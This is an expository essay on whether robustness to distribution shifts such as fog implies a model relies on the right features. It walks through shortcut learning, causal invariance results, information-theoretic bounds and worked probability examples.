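# Robustness and being right for the right reasons: does one imply the other?

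## What the question is: robustness, generalisation and the right reasons

Machine-learning models learn a rule from examples, and people then apply the rule to inputs that differ from those examples. A network that finds cars in photographs may have trained mostly on pictures from clear days and then have to work in fog. Researchers call a model robust if its performance holds up under such a change. Whether it is right for the right reasons is a separate question, since it might base its answers on the shape of the car or on the road that usually lies under it. We need an argument before concluding that a model that has learned what a car looks like will work in fog, or that one that works in fog has learned what a car looks like.

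The usual illustration is a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and trained the network on half of them. It sorted the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

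This probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected versions from several decades and found that they disagree about nearly everything, including the date, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the photos differed in cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed. None of the versions can be traced to a primary source. Jeff Kaufman had already noticed, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992 in almost the same words, once as a "legend" and once as fact.

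The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, in about 1963, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone ever checked. At about that time, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs, which they described in 1964. They reported no such failure, and because their method reduced the pictures to something like outlines, Gwern doubts that it could have picked up overall brightness.

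This kind of failure does happen, though. Gwern quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed insects in alcohol one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier was using them to tell the classes apart.

### Weather as a cue and weather as a disturbance

In the tank story, weather is a cue. It carries information about the answer only because of how someone collected the photographs, and a cloudy sky doesn't make a tank look less like a tank. Fog in front of a car, however, may have no correlation with the presence of cars. It causes trouble because it reduces contrast, so the car no longer resembles the cars in the training pictures.

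Fog could be both a cue and a disturbance, for example if most of the foggy training pictures came from an empty test track. But the two failures have nearly opposite causes. The tank network failed because its output depended only on the weather, while a car detector that fails in fog may never have used the weather as evidence.

### Invariance, robustness and risk

Call anything that changes the input but not the correct answer a *nuisance factor*. Fog in a photograph of a car is one, since the car is still there. Let f be the model, x an input, and T a change to the input such as "add fog of this density". A *perturbation class* is a specified set of such changes, for instance all fog densities up to some limit. The model has *invariance* to the class if

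f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in the class and every input x.

One can also require that T leave the model's internal representation unchanged. This representation, h(x), is the list of numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The requirement is stronger because if h(T(x)) = h(x), the answers must agree too, while two different representations can still lead to the same answer.

Invariance by itself is cheap. A detector that answers "no car" to every picture is perfectly invariant to fog. So one also needs a measure of being right, and the standard one is *risk*, the average loss:

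R_p(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], where the pairs (x, y) come from the distribution p.

Here y is the correct answer and L is the loss from answering f(x) when the correct answer is y. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. Training reduces the risk under the training distribution. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and use. If q is the distribution in use, the user cares about R_q(f), which averages the same loss for the same model over different inputs.

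*Robustness* means keeping performance under a stated perturbation class. Write T(p) for the distribution that results when T acts on every input from p. For some tolerance α, which somebody has to choose,

R_T(p)(f) ≤ R_p(f) + α for every T in the class.

Invariance guarantees stable average performance. If fog changes neither the correct answer nor the model's answer, then every loss stays the same, and so does the average. But average performance can stay stable without invariance. A model might get 90 of 100 pictures right in sunshine and 90 right in fog, but a different 90. That is one reason to be wary of measuring robustness by accuracy alone, a practice that *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises as lacking a theoretical justification.

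In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness by a target (say, accuracy), a modifier (the weather where people use the model), a domain (which kinds of weather count) and a tolerance (how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable). A claim that omits any of these is incomplete, so nobody could test the bare claim "this model is robust". Freiesleben and Grote also think that a universal domain makes little sense, because every model's performance drops on some distribution.

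The class can also be too broad in a less obvious way. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, treats robust behaviour as behaviour that stays the same on all relevantly similar inputs. Suppose that "relevantly similar" means closer than some fixed distance, and that any realistic image can be morphed into any other by a continuous path of realistic images. Then a model that never changes its answer between similar images must give the same answer to every realistic image, because the path can be divided into steps shorter than that distance. Fog raises a version of the same problem, since many small increases eventually hide the car completely. A sensible class includes only densities through which a person could still make out the car.

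*Generalisation* is performing well on inputs that the model did not train on, whether they come from the same distribution as the training data or a different one. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) uses "generalizability" only for the same-distribution case and counts it as one part of robustness, which also covers performance outside the distribution. Freiesleben and Grote likewise regard same-distribution generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

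Xu and Mannor proved in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness means, roughly, that the average loss on nearly all fresh samples is close to the average loss on the training sample. This definition does not cover changes in conditions, such as fog, so the theorem does not settle how robustness to those changes relates to generalisation.

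### Data as a set of attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, offer a tidy way to say what changes when conditions change. They describe each input x by a list of attributes y¹, …, yᴷ. One attribute is the label, the thing the model should predict, and the others are nuisance attributes. For a road camera the label might be "car" or "no car", and weather, time of day and type of road would be nuisance attributes. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

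p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ).

The factor p(y¹, …, yᴷ) is the probability of each combination of attributes, and p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ) is the distribution of images with a given combination. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes only how often combinations occur. For example, cars in fog look the same in every dataset, but one dataset may have many such pictures and another none. Their test data contain every combination equally often, and the three shifts differ in how the training data depart from that balance.

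| Shift | Condition on the training data | With cars and weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | Two attributes correlate in training but not in the test | Most of the clear pictures show a car and most of the foggy ones an empty road |
| Low-data drift | A value v of some attribute is far rarer than in the test: p_train(v) ≪ p_test(v) | One training picture in a thousand has fog |
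| Unseen data shift | The value never occurs in training: p_train(v) = 0 but p_test(v) > 0 | Training has clear skies, rain and snow, but no fog |

Unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift. For this shift, Wiles and colleagues require the training data to contain at least two other values of the attribute. Training on sun, rain and snow gives a network a chance to learn that weather is irrelevant, which training on clear skies alone does not, so it is then fair to test whether what the network learned extends to fog.

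The tank story is a spurious correlation, and fog on a camera that has never met it is an unseen value. With only a label and one nuisance attribute, the two kinds of trouble even sit in different terms of one equation:

p(label) = Σ p(label | weather) · p(weather), summing over the kinds of weather.

Spurious correlation changes p(label | weather), and the other two shifts change p(weather).

The scheme is only as good as the list of attributes, which a person has to draw up. The list may treat "fog" as a single value although it covers everything from light haze to near-zero visibility, and the network may already have learned most of what it needs for fog from training on heavy snow. Strictly, an *unseen shift* is of a type absent from all the training data, including the pretraining data, so ordinary fog will rarely qualify for models pretrained on a huge stock of web images.

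Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on much the same distinction. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, p its distribution in training and q its distribution in the test. Sort the values of z into a set A, which occur in only one of the two, and a set B, which occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over A;

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over B, where the sum runs over the labels y.

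Both shifts lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that rarely occur. In the tank story, suppose that half of the photographs in each collection are cloudy. In training, every cloudy picture has a tank and no sunny one does, while in the Pentagon's collection half of each kind do. The diversity shift is 0 because both kinds of weather occur in both collections. The chance of a tank given the weather changes from 1 for cloudy pictures and 0 for sunny ones to ½ for both, so the formula (with sums in place of integrals) gives a correlation shift of ½. If a car detector is instead trained only in clear weather and tested only in fog, with cars equally common in both, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. As recently as 2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms*, a paper on a family of additive models, called this distinction particularly useful.

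### The right reasons

A *core feature* is a property of the input that predicts the correct answer in every condition of interest. For a car, this is roughly its shape. A *shortcut*, or spurious cue, predicts the answer in the training data but not in other conditions. A model is *right for the right reasons* if it gets correct answers by relying on core features and not on shortcuts. A model may rely on both, so being right for the right reasons is a matter of degree.

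Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary testing cannot distinguish a model that learned the intended rule from one that learned a shortcut. In their example, pictures show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules sort the pictures correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set from the same source has the same regularities, so all three rules succeed on it. Changing the size of the objects makes the pixel rule fail, and moving them makes the position rule fail.

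Which rule a network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning method favour one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Architecture is part of this bias. For example, a convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes it poorly suited to learning the rule about position. The training data, the loss and the optimisation method also affect which rule the network learns.

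What counts as core depends on the conditions of interest, and people can disagree about those. Gwern discusses skin-cancer classifiers that may respond to rulers in the photograph. Dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler is useful evidence of malignancy in their clinic for as long as they keep measuring. It becomes a shortcut when patients start to send in their own pictures.

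If failure under a shift is what makes a reason wrong, then right reasons bring robustness by definition. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on tests from the training distribution and fail on others, and they describe rules that use the intended features as working on both. Hornischer similarly writes of a cow classifier that succeeds "for the wrong reasons and hence fails" away from grass. The definitions above avoid this circularity. Whether a feature is core depends on how it relates to the answer in the world, and whether a model is robust depends on its risk under a class of changes, so how often robustness accompanies the use of core features is an open question.

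### Two claims and four combinations

The question comes down to two claims.

One claim is that right reasons bring invariance, so a model that relies on core features will keep its answers when a nuisance factor changes. The converse is that invariance shows right reasons, so a model that keeps its answers under such a change must be relying on core features.

The two claims are converses, so proving one would leave the other open. If right reasons bring invariance, developers can focus on getting the features right and need not collect pictures of every kind of weather. Theorists have used causal diagrams to prove versions of this under certain assumptions. If invariance shows right reasons, a tester can drive a car through fog and learn something about which features its network uses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests outside the training distribution because failing them exposes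 shortcuts. Treating a pass as proof that there are no shortcuts is a further inference. It is an easy one to make when a network passes a *corruption benchmark*, a test set of ordinary images with artificial noise, blur or weather added (ImageNet-C is the best known).

A model can be robust or fragile, and its reasons can be right or wrong. It is easy to imagine a driving system for each of the four combinations. In these examples, the perturbation class is fog through which an alert driver could still see everything that matters.

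A model can be both robust and right for the right reasons. For example, a pedestrian detector might restore the contrast of each picture, then recognise people by the outline of head, trunk and legs. It would find the same people in fog as in clear weather.

Suppose a network reads speed limits from the digits on the sign, as a driver should. Its early layers respond to sharp edges. Fog softens those edges, so the network misreads a 30 as an 80 and the car speeds up. This system is fragile even though its reasons are right. If such systems are common, then having the right reasons does not generally make a system invariant.

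A third network detects cars by the dark shadow underneath them. Fog removes the shadow and the network misses the car, so it is fragile and relies on the wrong reasons. It looks the same as the sign reader on a fog test, but the two need different repairs. Foggy training pictures might be enough to fix the sign reader. The shadow detector has a problem even if nobody ever drives it in fog, because it will also miss cars on an overcast day.

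The last case, a model that is robust for the wrong reasons, is the awkward one. Suppose a company's training and test footage shows pedestrians only on zebra crossings, and every crossing in it has pedestrians on it. Its pedestrian detector learns to detect the stripes rather than the people. Stripes stay more visible in fog than a person's outline does, so the detector passes the fog test easily. But on a clear afternoon it misses a child who steps out between two parked cars, away from any crossing.

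In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey describe a related case in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent can keep all its competence in new surroundings but use it to pursue the wrong objective, which carries different risks from failing to do anything useful.

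## Does relying on the right features guarantee invariance to weather?

Relying on the right features guarantees invariance to weather if the weather doesn't change those features. The proof is short, and much of the theoretical case for "yes" consists of versions of it. Fog doesn't meet the condition, because it changes how the car itself looks.

In *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) expressed the practical hope behind the proofs. They contrasted two ways of making a face recogniser cope with lighting. The first, robustness by inclusion, is to train it on faces under many kinds of light, so that it learns to connect each kind with each person. They expected this to fail under light that was not in the training data. The second, robustness by exclusion, is to remove information about lighting from the network's internal representation. They expected this to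 extend to unseen lighting, since the representation would contain no lighting information to cause errors.

### When the nuisance leaves the right features alone

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, draw the situation as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. An arrow runs from the label to the core features, and another from the core features to the picture. The nuisance has an arrow to the picture but none to the core features. A dashed line joins the label and the nuisance, which are correlated although neither causes the other. In the tank story, the label is "tank", the core features are the tank's outline, and the nuisance is the sky. The label and the sky are correlated because somebody photographed the tanks on cloudy days.

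Now let the dashed line change and keep everything else fixed. With y for the label, x* for the core features, v for the nuisance and x for the picture, this gives a family of distributions:

p_t(y, v, x*, x) = p(y) · p_t(v | y) · p(x* | y) · p(x | x*, v).

The members of the family differ only in the factor p_t(v | y). If a predictor uses only x*, its risk depends on just p(y) and p(x* | y), so its risk is the same for every member. Makar and colleagues call this *risk invariance*.

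Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, give a proof that shows where the risk of other predictors comes from. Let R(v, y) be the average loss on pictures with nuisance v and label y. These averages are the same throughout the family, and the total risk is a weighted mean of them:

R_t = Σ p(y) · p_t(v | y) · R(v, y), summing over v and y.

If the predictions are independent of the nuisance among pictures with the same label, then R(v, y) doesn't depend on v, so changing the weights p_t(v | y) makes no difference. Invented error rates for two tank detectors show the effect for a set of pictures in which half contain tanks.

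| | Detector that uses the outline | Detector that leans on the sky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks missed under cloud | 10% | 2% |
| Tanks missed in sunshine | 10% | 40% |
| False alarms under cloud | 4% | 30% |
| False alarms in sunshine | 4% | 2% |
| Total error if 90% of tanks and 10% of empty scenes are cloudy | 7% | 5.3% |
| Total error if half of each are cloudy | 7% | 18.5% |
| Total error if 10% of tanks and 90% of empty scenes are cloudy | 7% | 31.7% |

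If the training data look like the fifth row, ordinary training will produce a model that relies on the sky, because 5.3% is less than 7%. Makar and D'Amour saw this pattern in chest X-rays. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network did best on test data with the same proportions, and its performance fell quickly as the proportions changed. A network penalized for encoding the patient's sex did worse than the ordinary network at the training proportions but better at the proportions furthest from them.

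The same theory gives a way to find the outline detector. Makar and colleagues weight each training picture by p(y)p(v)/p(y, v), which makes the label and the nuisance independent in the weighted data. They prove that the best predictor for those data uses only the core features. With the proportions in the fifth row, a tank in sunshine would count nine times as much as a tank under cloud. In the original story, though, there were no pictures of tanks in sunshine, so weighting could not make the label independent of the weather.

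Risk invariance concerns averages. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study a stricter condition on individual inputs. Let X(z) be the input that would have resulted if the nuisance had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor has *counterfactual invariance* if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. With weather as the nuisance, this is the invariance of the previous section.

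A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the nuisance does not affect. For photographs, the label is a cause of the input. In this case, Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk of all invariant predictors in new conditions, as long as only the non-causal link between label and nuisance changes and each label stays as common as before.

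But the best invariant predictor need not be the best predictor to have in the worst case. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance. Very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, and these really are more helpful. Detail is then a good reason for the prediction, and it would stay one on any website, but it depends on sentiment, so an invariant predictor has to ignore it. The two predictors coincide if the association is "purely spurious", meaning that nothing the nuisance touches adds information about the label once one knows the nuisance and the untouched part of the input. (The proof also needs each value of the nuisance to occur with more than one label.)

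### A representation with nothing to spare

The causal proofs require someone to name the nuisance. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, have an argument that covers all nuisances at once. It uses *mutual information*, I(a; b), which measures in bits how much learning a reduces one's uncertainty about b, and which is zero exactly when a and b are independent. Let x be the input, y the correct answer and z the network's representation of x. (The letter z no longer stands for a nuisance.) Their definitions are:

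- z is *sufficient* if I(z; y) = I(x; y), so that it keeps everything the input reveals about the answer;
- z is *minimal* if I(z; x) is as small as it can be for a sufficient representation;
- n is a *nuisance* if it affects x and I(y; n) = 0;
- z is *invariant* to n if I(z; n) = 0.

For every sufficient representation and every nuisance that reaches z only through x, they prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

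The proof starts from the fact that processing cannot create information, so z contains no more information about y and n together than about x: I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x). The left side equals I(z; n) + I(z; y | n). Because y and n are independent, I(z; y | n) is at least I(z; y), which equals I(x; y) by sufficiency. Subtracting I(x; y) from both sides gives the bound, I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

Suppose that every picture x determines the label y, which is whether it contains a car, and that half of the pictures do. Then I(x; y) is one bit. A sufficient representation with five bits of information about the picture can have at most four bits about the weather, and one with a single bit can have none. Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance always comes within a certain distance of the bound, which is at most the uncertainty about y that remains after seeing x. So if x determines y,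 a sufficient representation is invariant to every nuisance if and only if it is minimal.

They also argue that networks tend towards minimality without special effort. Noise during training and narrow layers limit how much of the input gets through. Under some assumptions about the distribution of the weights, the information the weights hold about the training data also limits the information in the representation.

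If all this holds, a developer who trains a good enough network gets invariance to fog without extra work, but only when fog is independent of the answer, as the definition of a nuisance requires. In the tank photographs, the sky determined the answer. A representation that recorded only "cloudy or sunny" would be both sufficient and minimal for those photographs, so compression gives no reason to prefer the tank to the sky.

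Sufficiency also depends on the distribution. Achille and Soatto note that a network may not achieve it if the test distribution is entirely different from the training distribution. The edges that identify a car in clear air may not be enough to identify one in fog.

### What fog does to the right feature

In the causal diagram, the nuisance has no arrow to the core features. Makar and D'Amour say that their result would change if it had one, as with heart traces, where the same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult. Fog does have such an arrow, because it reduces the contrast of the car's outline before the light reaches the lens. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image faults by the stage at which they arise, and fog belongs to the environment, which comes before the sensor and the image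 processing.

A small calculation shows what follows. Let y = +1 mean "car" and y = −1 "no car", with both equally common. The core feature is

x = a·y + e,

where e is standard normal noise and a is the strength of the signal. Say that a = 2 in clear air and a = 0.5 in fog. The model sees only x, so there is no shortcut for it to take. It answers "car" when x is above zero. When there is a car, this is correct if e > −a, which has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By symmetry the same holds when there is no car. The accuracy is therefore

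- Φ(2) = 97.7% in clear air;
- Φ(0.5) = 69.1% in fog.

The model uses only the right feature and uses it as well as possible. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of a car given x are 2ax, which is positive exactly when x is positive, whatever the value of a. Training on foggy pictures would lead to the same rule. The model's accuracy is 28.6 points lower in fog because x contains less information about the car, and only another source of information could restore the lost accuracy.

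"Invariance" could therefore refer to three different things here.

| What might stay the same | Condition | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | One rule is optimal in clear air and in fog | Holds |
| The predictions | Each scene gets the same answer in clear air and in fog | Fails for 28.6% of scenes |
| The accuracy | The error rate is the same in both | Fails: 97.7% against 69.1% |

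The figure for predictions assumes that each scene keeps its noise e when the fog comes in. The answer for a scene with a car then flips if e is between −2 and −0.5. Every flip is from right to wrong, so the share of flipped answers equals the loss of accuracy.

We could still require the predictions to be invariant. As the fog gradually thickens and a falls from 2 to 0.5, the value of x for a given scene shifts by 1.5, and the answer must not change along the way. The ranges of x for different scenes overlap and together cover the whole number line, so the model has to give the same answer everywhere, and it will be right half of the time. Hornischer's argument about paths between images has the same structure. In this example, a model can be strictly invariant to fog only if it ignores the car, and it then does worse in fog than the model whose predictions change. This is an extreme case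 of what Veitch and colleagues found with detailed reviews.

Achille and Soatto's argument doesn't rule out this example either. In an equal mix of clear and foggy scenes, fog is independent of the label and so counts as a nuisance by their definition. The probability of a car still rises steadily with x, so a sufficient representation has to keep the exact value of x, and the minimal one is x itself. But x contains information about the fog, since the average of x² is 5 in clear air and 1.25 in fog. So x is minimal and sufficient but not invariant to fog, which is possible because x doesn't determine whether there is a car. Achille and Soatto allow for such cases by calling the minimal representation "maximally insensitive", which means only that no other sufficient representation holds less information about the nuisance.

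The rule is the same in clear air and fog only because half of the scenes have cars. If only one scene in ten has a car, the rule with the fewest errors classifies a scene as having a car when x is above ln(9)/(2a), which is 0.55 in clear air and 2.2 in fog. With the fog threshold, the rule would detect fewer than one in twenty of the cars in fog.

Failure in fog is not inevitable. If fog weakened the noise as much as the signal, x would shrink to a quarter of its value but keep its sign, so the rule, the predictions and the accuracy would not change. How much accuracy a system loses depends on how much noise remains once the signal has faded.

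### A learned detector outside its training range

In the calculation, the model receives x directly. A real network must compute its core features from pixels, using a function learned from examples. Makar and colleagues assume that some function recovers the core features exactly from the picture, but this does not establish whether a network has learned that function, or for which pictures.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, list two assumptions that make generalisation to new conditions possible. The first is that two scenes with different core features never produce the same picture, unless those features imply the same probabilities for the label. Dense fog breaks this assumption, because a street with a car and a street without one both become a grey rectangle. The second is that the training conditions together cover the whole range of the core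 features. Without this coverage, generalisation can be impossible even in a simple linear problem. Vuong and colleagues add that networks cannot effectively approximate many nonlinear functions outside the range of their training data.

Suppose that the edges of cars have strengths between 2 and 10 on some scale in clear pictures, and that fog reduces them to 1. Two networks trained only on clear pictures could agree on all of them and respond completely differently to edges of strength 1, because training never constrained those responses. Judging by clear pictures alone, both networks have learned the outline of a car. So a claim that a network "relies on the right features" needs to specify a range of inputs, just as a claim that it is "robust" needs to specify a class of perturbations.

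The proof of risk invariance has a related gap. When Makar and D'Amour move from the proof to learning a predictor from data, they assume that every combination of label and nuisance in the test data also occurs in training, because a network cannot learn to handle combinations that are missing from its training data. The guarantee therefore applies when the training data includes fog and only the frequency with which fog and cars occur together changes. Wiles and colleagues call this kind of shift a spurious correlation. If the training data contains no fog, the shift is an unseen one and the guarantee no longer applies.

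The same gap weakens the case for achieving robustness by excluding weather from the representation. A network can learn to remove the effects of sun, rain and snow, but the function that removes them is also learned, so it may not work on fog either.

### Which invariance to ask for

Developers who want invariance usually impose a statistical condition on the network's representation during training. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, found that the popular conditions often contradict one another, and that none of the methods consistently beats ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. They explain this by the causal structure of the data. They consider environments, such as hospitals or cities, that share the same causal relations and differ only in the non-causal association between label and nuisance. They prove that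 only three families of causal structure fit this description, and that each has its own correct condition.

| Causal structure | Example | Correct condition on the representation | Does it make predictions robust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label and nuisance both cause the input | Eye disease and room lighting both affect a photograph of the retina | Independent of the environment among inputs with the same label | Yes, except for effects of a change in how common each label is |
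| The input influences the label, and a hidden factor affects label and nuisance | Readers judge whether a review is helpful; the writer's mood is the nuisance | Independent of the environment | Not without further assumptions |
| The input contains both causes and effects of the label | Medical tests that reflect causes and effects of a disease | Once one knows the representation, the environment adds nothing about the label | Yes |

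Detecting cars in photographs belongs in the top row. If cars appear in half of the pictures from a city and a tenth of those from a desert road, a perfect detector outputs "car" five times as often in the city. Its output therefore depends on the environment, which violates the condition in the middle row. Imposing that condition would force the network to miss cars in the city or detect cars that aren't there in the desert. The perfect detector does satisfy the condition in the top row, which only requires the network to treat pictures with cars alike in both places, and likewise pictures without cars.

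Wang and Veitch warn that the wrong condition may make a model depend more on the nuisance, and Veitch and colleagues had already seen this happen. In one of their experiments, a model had to tell from the text of a review whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", and its answer was not supposed to depend on the reviewer's sentiment. The product influences the text, so the structure is that of the top row. When they imposed the condition from the middle row, the model became more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. (Invariant risk minimisation, a well-known training method, relaxes the condition in the bottom row.)

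The qualification in the top row is mild. The outline detector from the tank example misses 10% of tanks and raises false alarms in 4% of empty scenes. Its total error is 7% if half of the scenes have tanks and 4.6% if a tenth of them do, even though the detector behaves the same way in both cases. Wang and Veitch expect such changes to be limited in practice, so for photographs they think an invariant representation will often lead to robust predictions. That is a reasonable case for "yes", as long as the nuisance leaves enough of the picture untouched to identify the object.

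### When the weather is evidence

A self-driving car has to choose its speed as well as detect other cars. Fog changes the correct speed, so a system that chose the same speed in fog as in sunshine would be dangerous. If both tasks use the same representation, it has to keep the information about fog that the detector was supposed to discard. Which associations are spurious therefore depends on the use, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst.

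Weather can be evidence even for detection. In the fog calculation, a measurement of x = 1 means a 98% probability of a car in clear air and 73% in fog. The yes-or-no answer is the same, but a planner needs the probability to decide whether to brake. A model that reported the same probability in clear air and fog would be wrong in at least one.

Fog also changes how much a network should rely on the background. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) pasted objects from ten classes, such as boats, zebras and buses, onto ten background colours in one dataset and ten kinds of scene in another. In most training pictures, each class appeared with its own background. One test broke this link, so networks had to ignore the background. In the other test, blur, fog, snow or one of a dozen other corruptions made the object hard to recognise, but the background always matched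 and so was a useful clue.

Ying and colleagues trained 170 networks on each dataset, and those that did better on the test with broken links tended to do worse on the test with corrupted objects. The correlation was −0.94 with coloured backgrounds and −0.88 with scenes. On coloured backgrounds, networks with ordinary training scored 29.1% with broken links and 95.2% with corrupted objects. Those trained with GroupDRO, which Ying and colleagues class as a method that aims at causal features, scored 40.9% and 90.6%. With scenes, four of the five methods of this kind scored lower on corrupted objects than ordinary training did.

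The correlations probably overstate the conflict. The researchers trained 110 of the 170 networks with their own method, varying how strongly it pushed the network towards the object or the background, so part of the correlation reflects that choice. With scenes, the method also beat ordinary training on both tests at once, scoring 36.8% and 73.9% against 35.4% and 71.9%.

An intervention gives better evidence that the trade-off is real. Ying and colleagues took ten networks with ordinary training on scenes and altered their internal representations so that information about the object overlapped with information about the background. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 35.3% on the test with broken links and rose from 82.5% to 87.4% on corrupted objects. However, their fog covered only the object. Real fog also covers the background, so context may help less on a road than it did here.

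The networks were small, but the trade-off also appears in the fog calculation, so it doesn't depend on their size. If we add a background cue b, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time, the log-odds of a car become 2ax + 2.2b. In fog, the best rule is now 90.1% accurate, compared with 69.1% using the car alone. If the cue then stops being informative, as on an unfamiliar road, the same rule's accuracy drops to 52.1%, which is worse than ignoring the background.

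The weights in this formula also depend on the weather. The log-odds are 4x + 2.2b in clear air and x + 2.2b in fog, so relative to the background, the car's own appearance should count four times as much in clear air as in fog. With the background cue available, the best rule is no longer the same in both kinds of weather, and a model with fixed weights would weight the evidence incorrectly in one of them.

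## Does invariance show that the right features were learned?

A classifier can pass every weather test without learning anything about the object it is supposed to detect. Suppose that half the pictures in a collection of road pictures contain a car. Most pictures with cars show tarmac and most of the others show grass, so the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. This figure is the same in every kind of weather, and tarmac and grass are still easy to tell apart in fog. One classifier uses only the background and labels a picture "car" whenever it shows tarmac.

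| Test pictures | Background agrees with the label | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | 95% | 95% |
| Fog | 95% | 95% |
| Any weather, with cars equally common on tarmac and grass | 50% | 50% |
| Any weather, with the agreement reversed | 5% | 5% |

The classifier is strictly invariant to fog, because fog never changes which background it detects. Adding rain, snow or darkness to the test doesn't change the average score, because the classifier scores 95% under each condition. Only a test that changes the link between background and label reveals the shortcut.

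A fog test can even favour the wrong model. In the previous section's fog calculation, the accuracy of a model that made the best possible use of the car alone fell from 97.7% to 69.1%. A tester comparing the two models in fog would choose the one that uses the background.

Invariance to weather therefore doesn't show that a model is right for the right reasons, though robustness to many more kinds of change might.

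### When robustness does require a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind. Its agents are systems that make decisions in pursuit of a goal. They include classifiers, since picking a label is a decision. A *causal Bayesian network* describes the agent's surroundings. It consists of a causal diagram, like those in the previous section, and the probabilities P(vᵢ | paᵢ) of each variable vᵢ given its direct causes paᵢ. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

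Shifts are interventions on this network. A *local intervention* changes a variable's value v to f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It might fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it or turn "yes" into "no". A mixture of interventions applies each one with some probability. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt chose this easier task because any knowledge an agent needs for known shifts is also necessary for unknown ones.

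They proved three theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** If an agent has zero regret under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies determine the causal diagram and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in each P(vᵢ | paᵢ) has a bound that is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. Weak arrows may be missing from the diagram.
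- **Theorem 3.** An accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy under any such shift. An approximate one gives policies whose regret grows linearly with the model's error.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. For example, a van's controller chooses between driving fast and driving slowly. Driving slowly has a utility of 0, and driving fast has a utility of 1 on a road with good grip and −3 on a slippery one. An observer knows these utilities but doesn't know that 70% of roads are slippery in rain and 10% in dry weather.

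First the observer makes it rain. If p is the chance of a slippery road in rain, the expected gain from driving fast is 1 − 4p. The controller drives slowly, which reveals only that p is more than ¼. So the observer mixes in a second intervention, which makes it rain but also fixes the grip as good, so that driving fast gains 1. If the first intervention has probability q, the expected gain from driving fast is

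q(1 − 4p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 4pq.

The best decision switches from fast to slow at q = 1/(4p). The observer varies q, sees the switch at 0.357 and works out that p = 0.7.

In dry weather the controller drives fast, so the observer mixes in an intervention that makes the road slippery. The controller now switches at q = 0.833, which implies that the road has a 10% chance of being slippery in dry weather. The chance in rain is 70%, so rain must affect grip. The observer can then work out how often it rains by finding another switching point with the rain left to chance. The general proof repeats this procedure one variable at a time, working backwards along the arrows from the utility.

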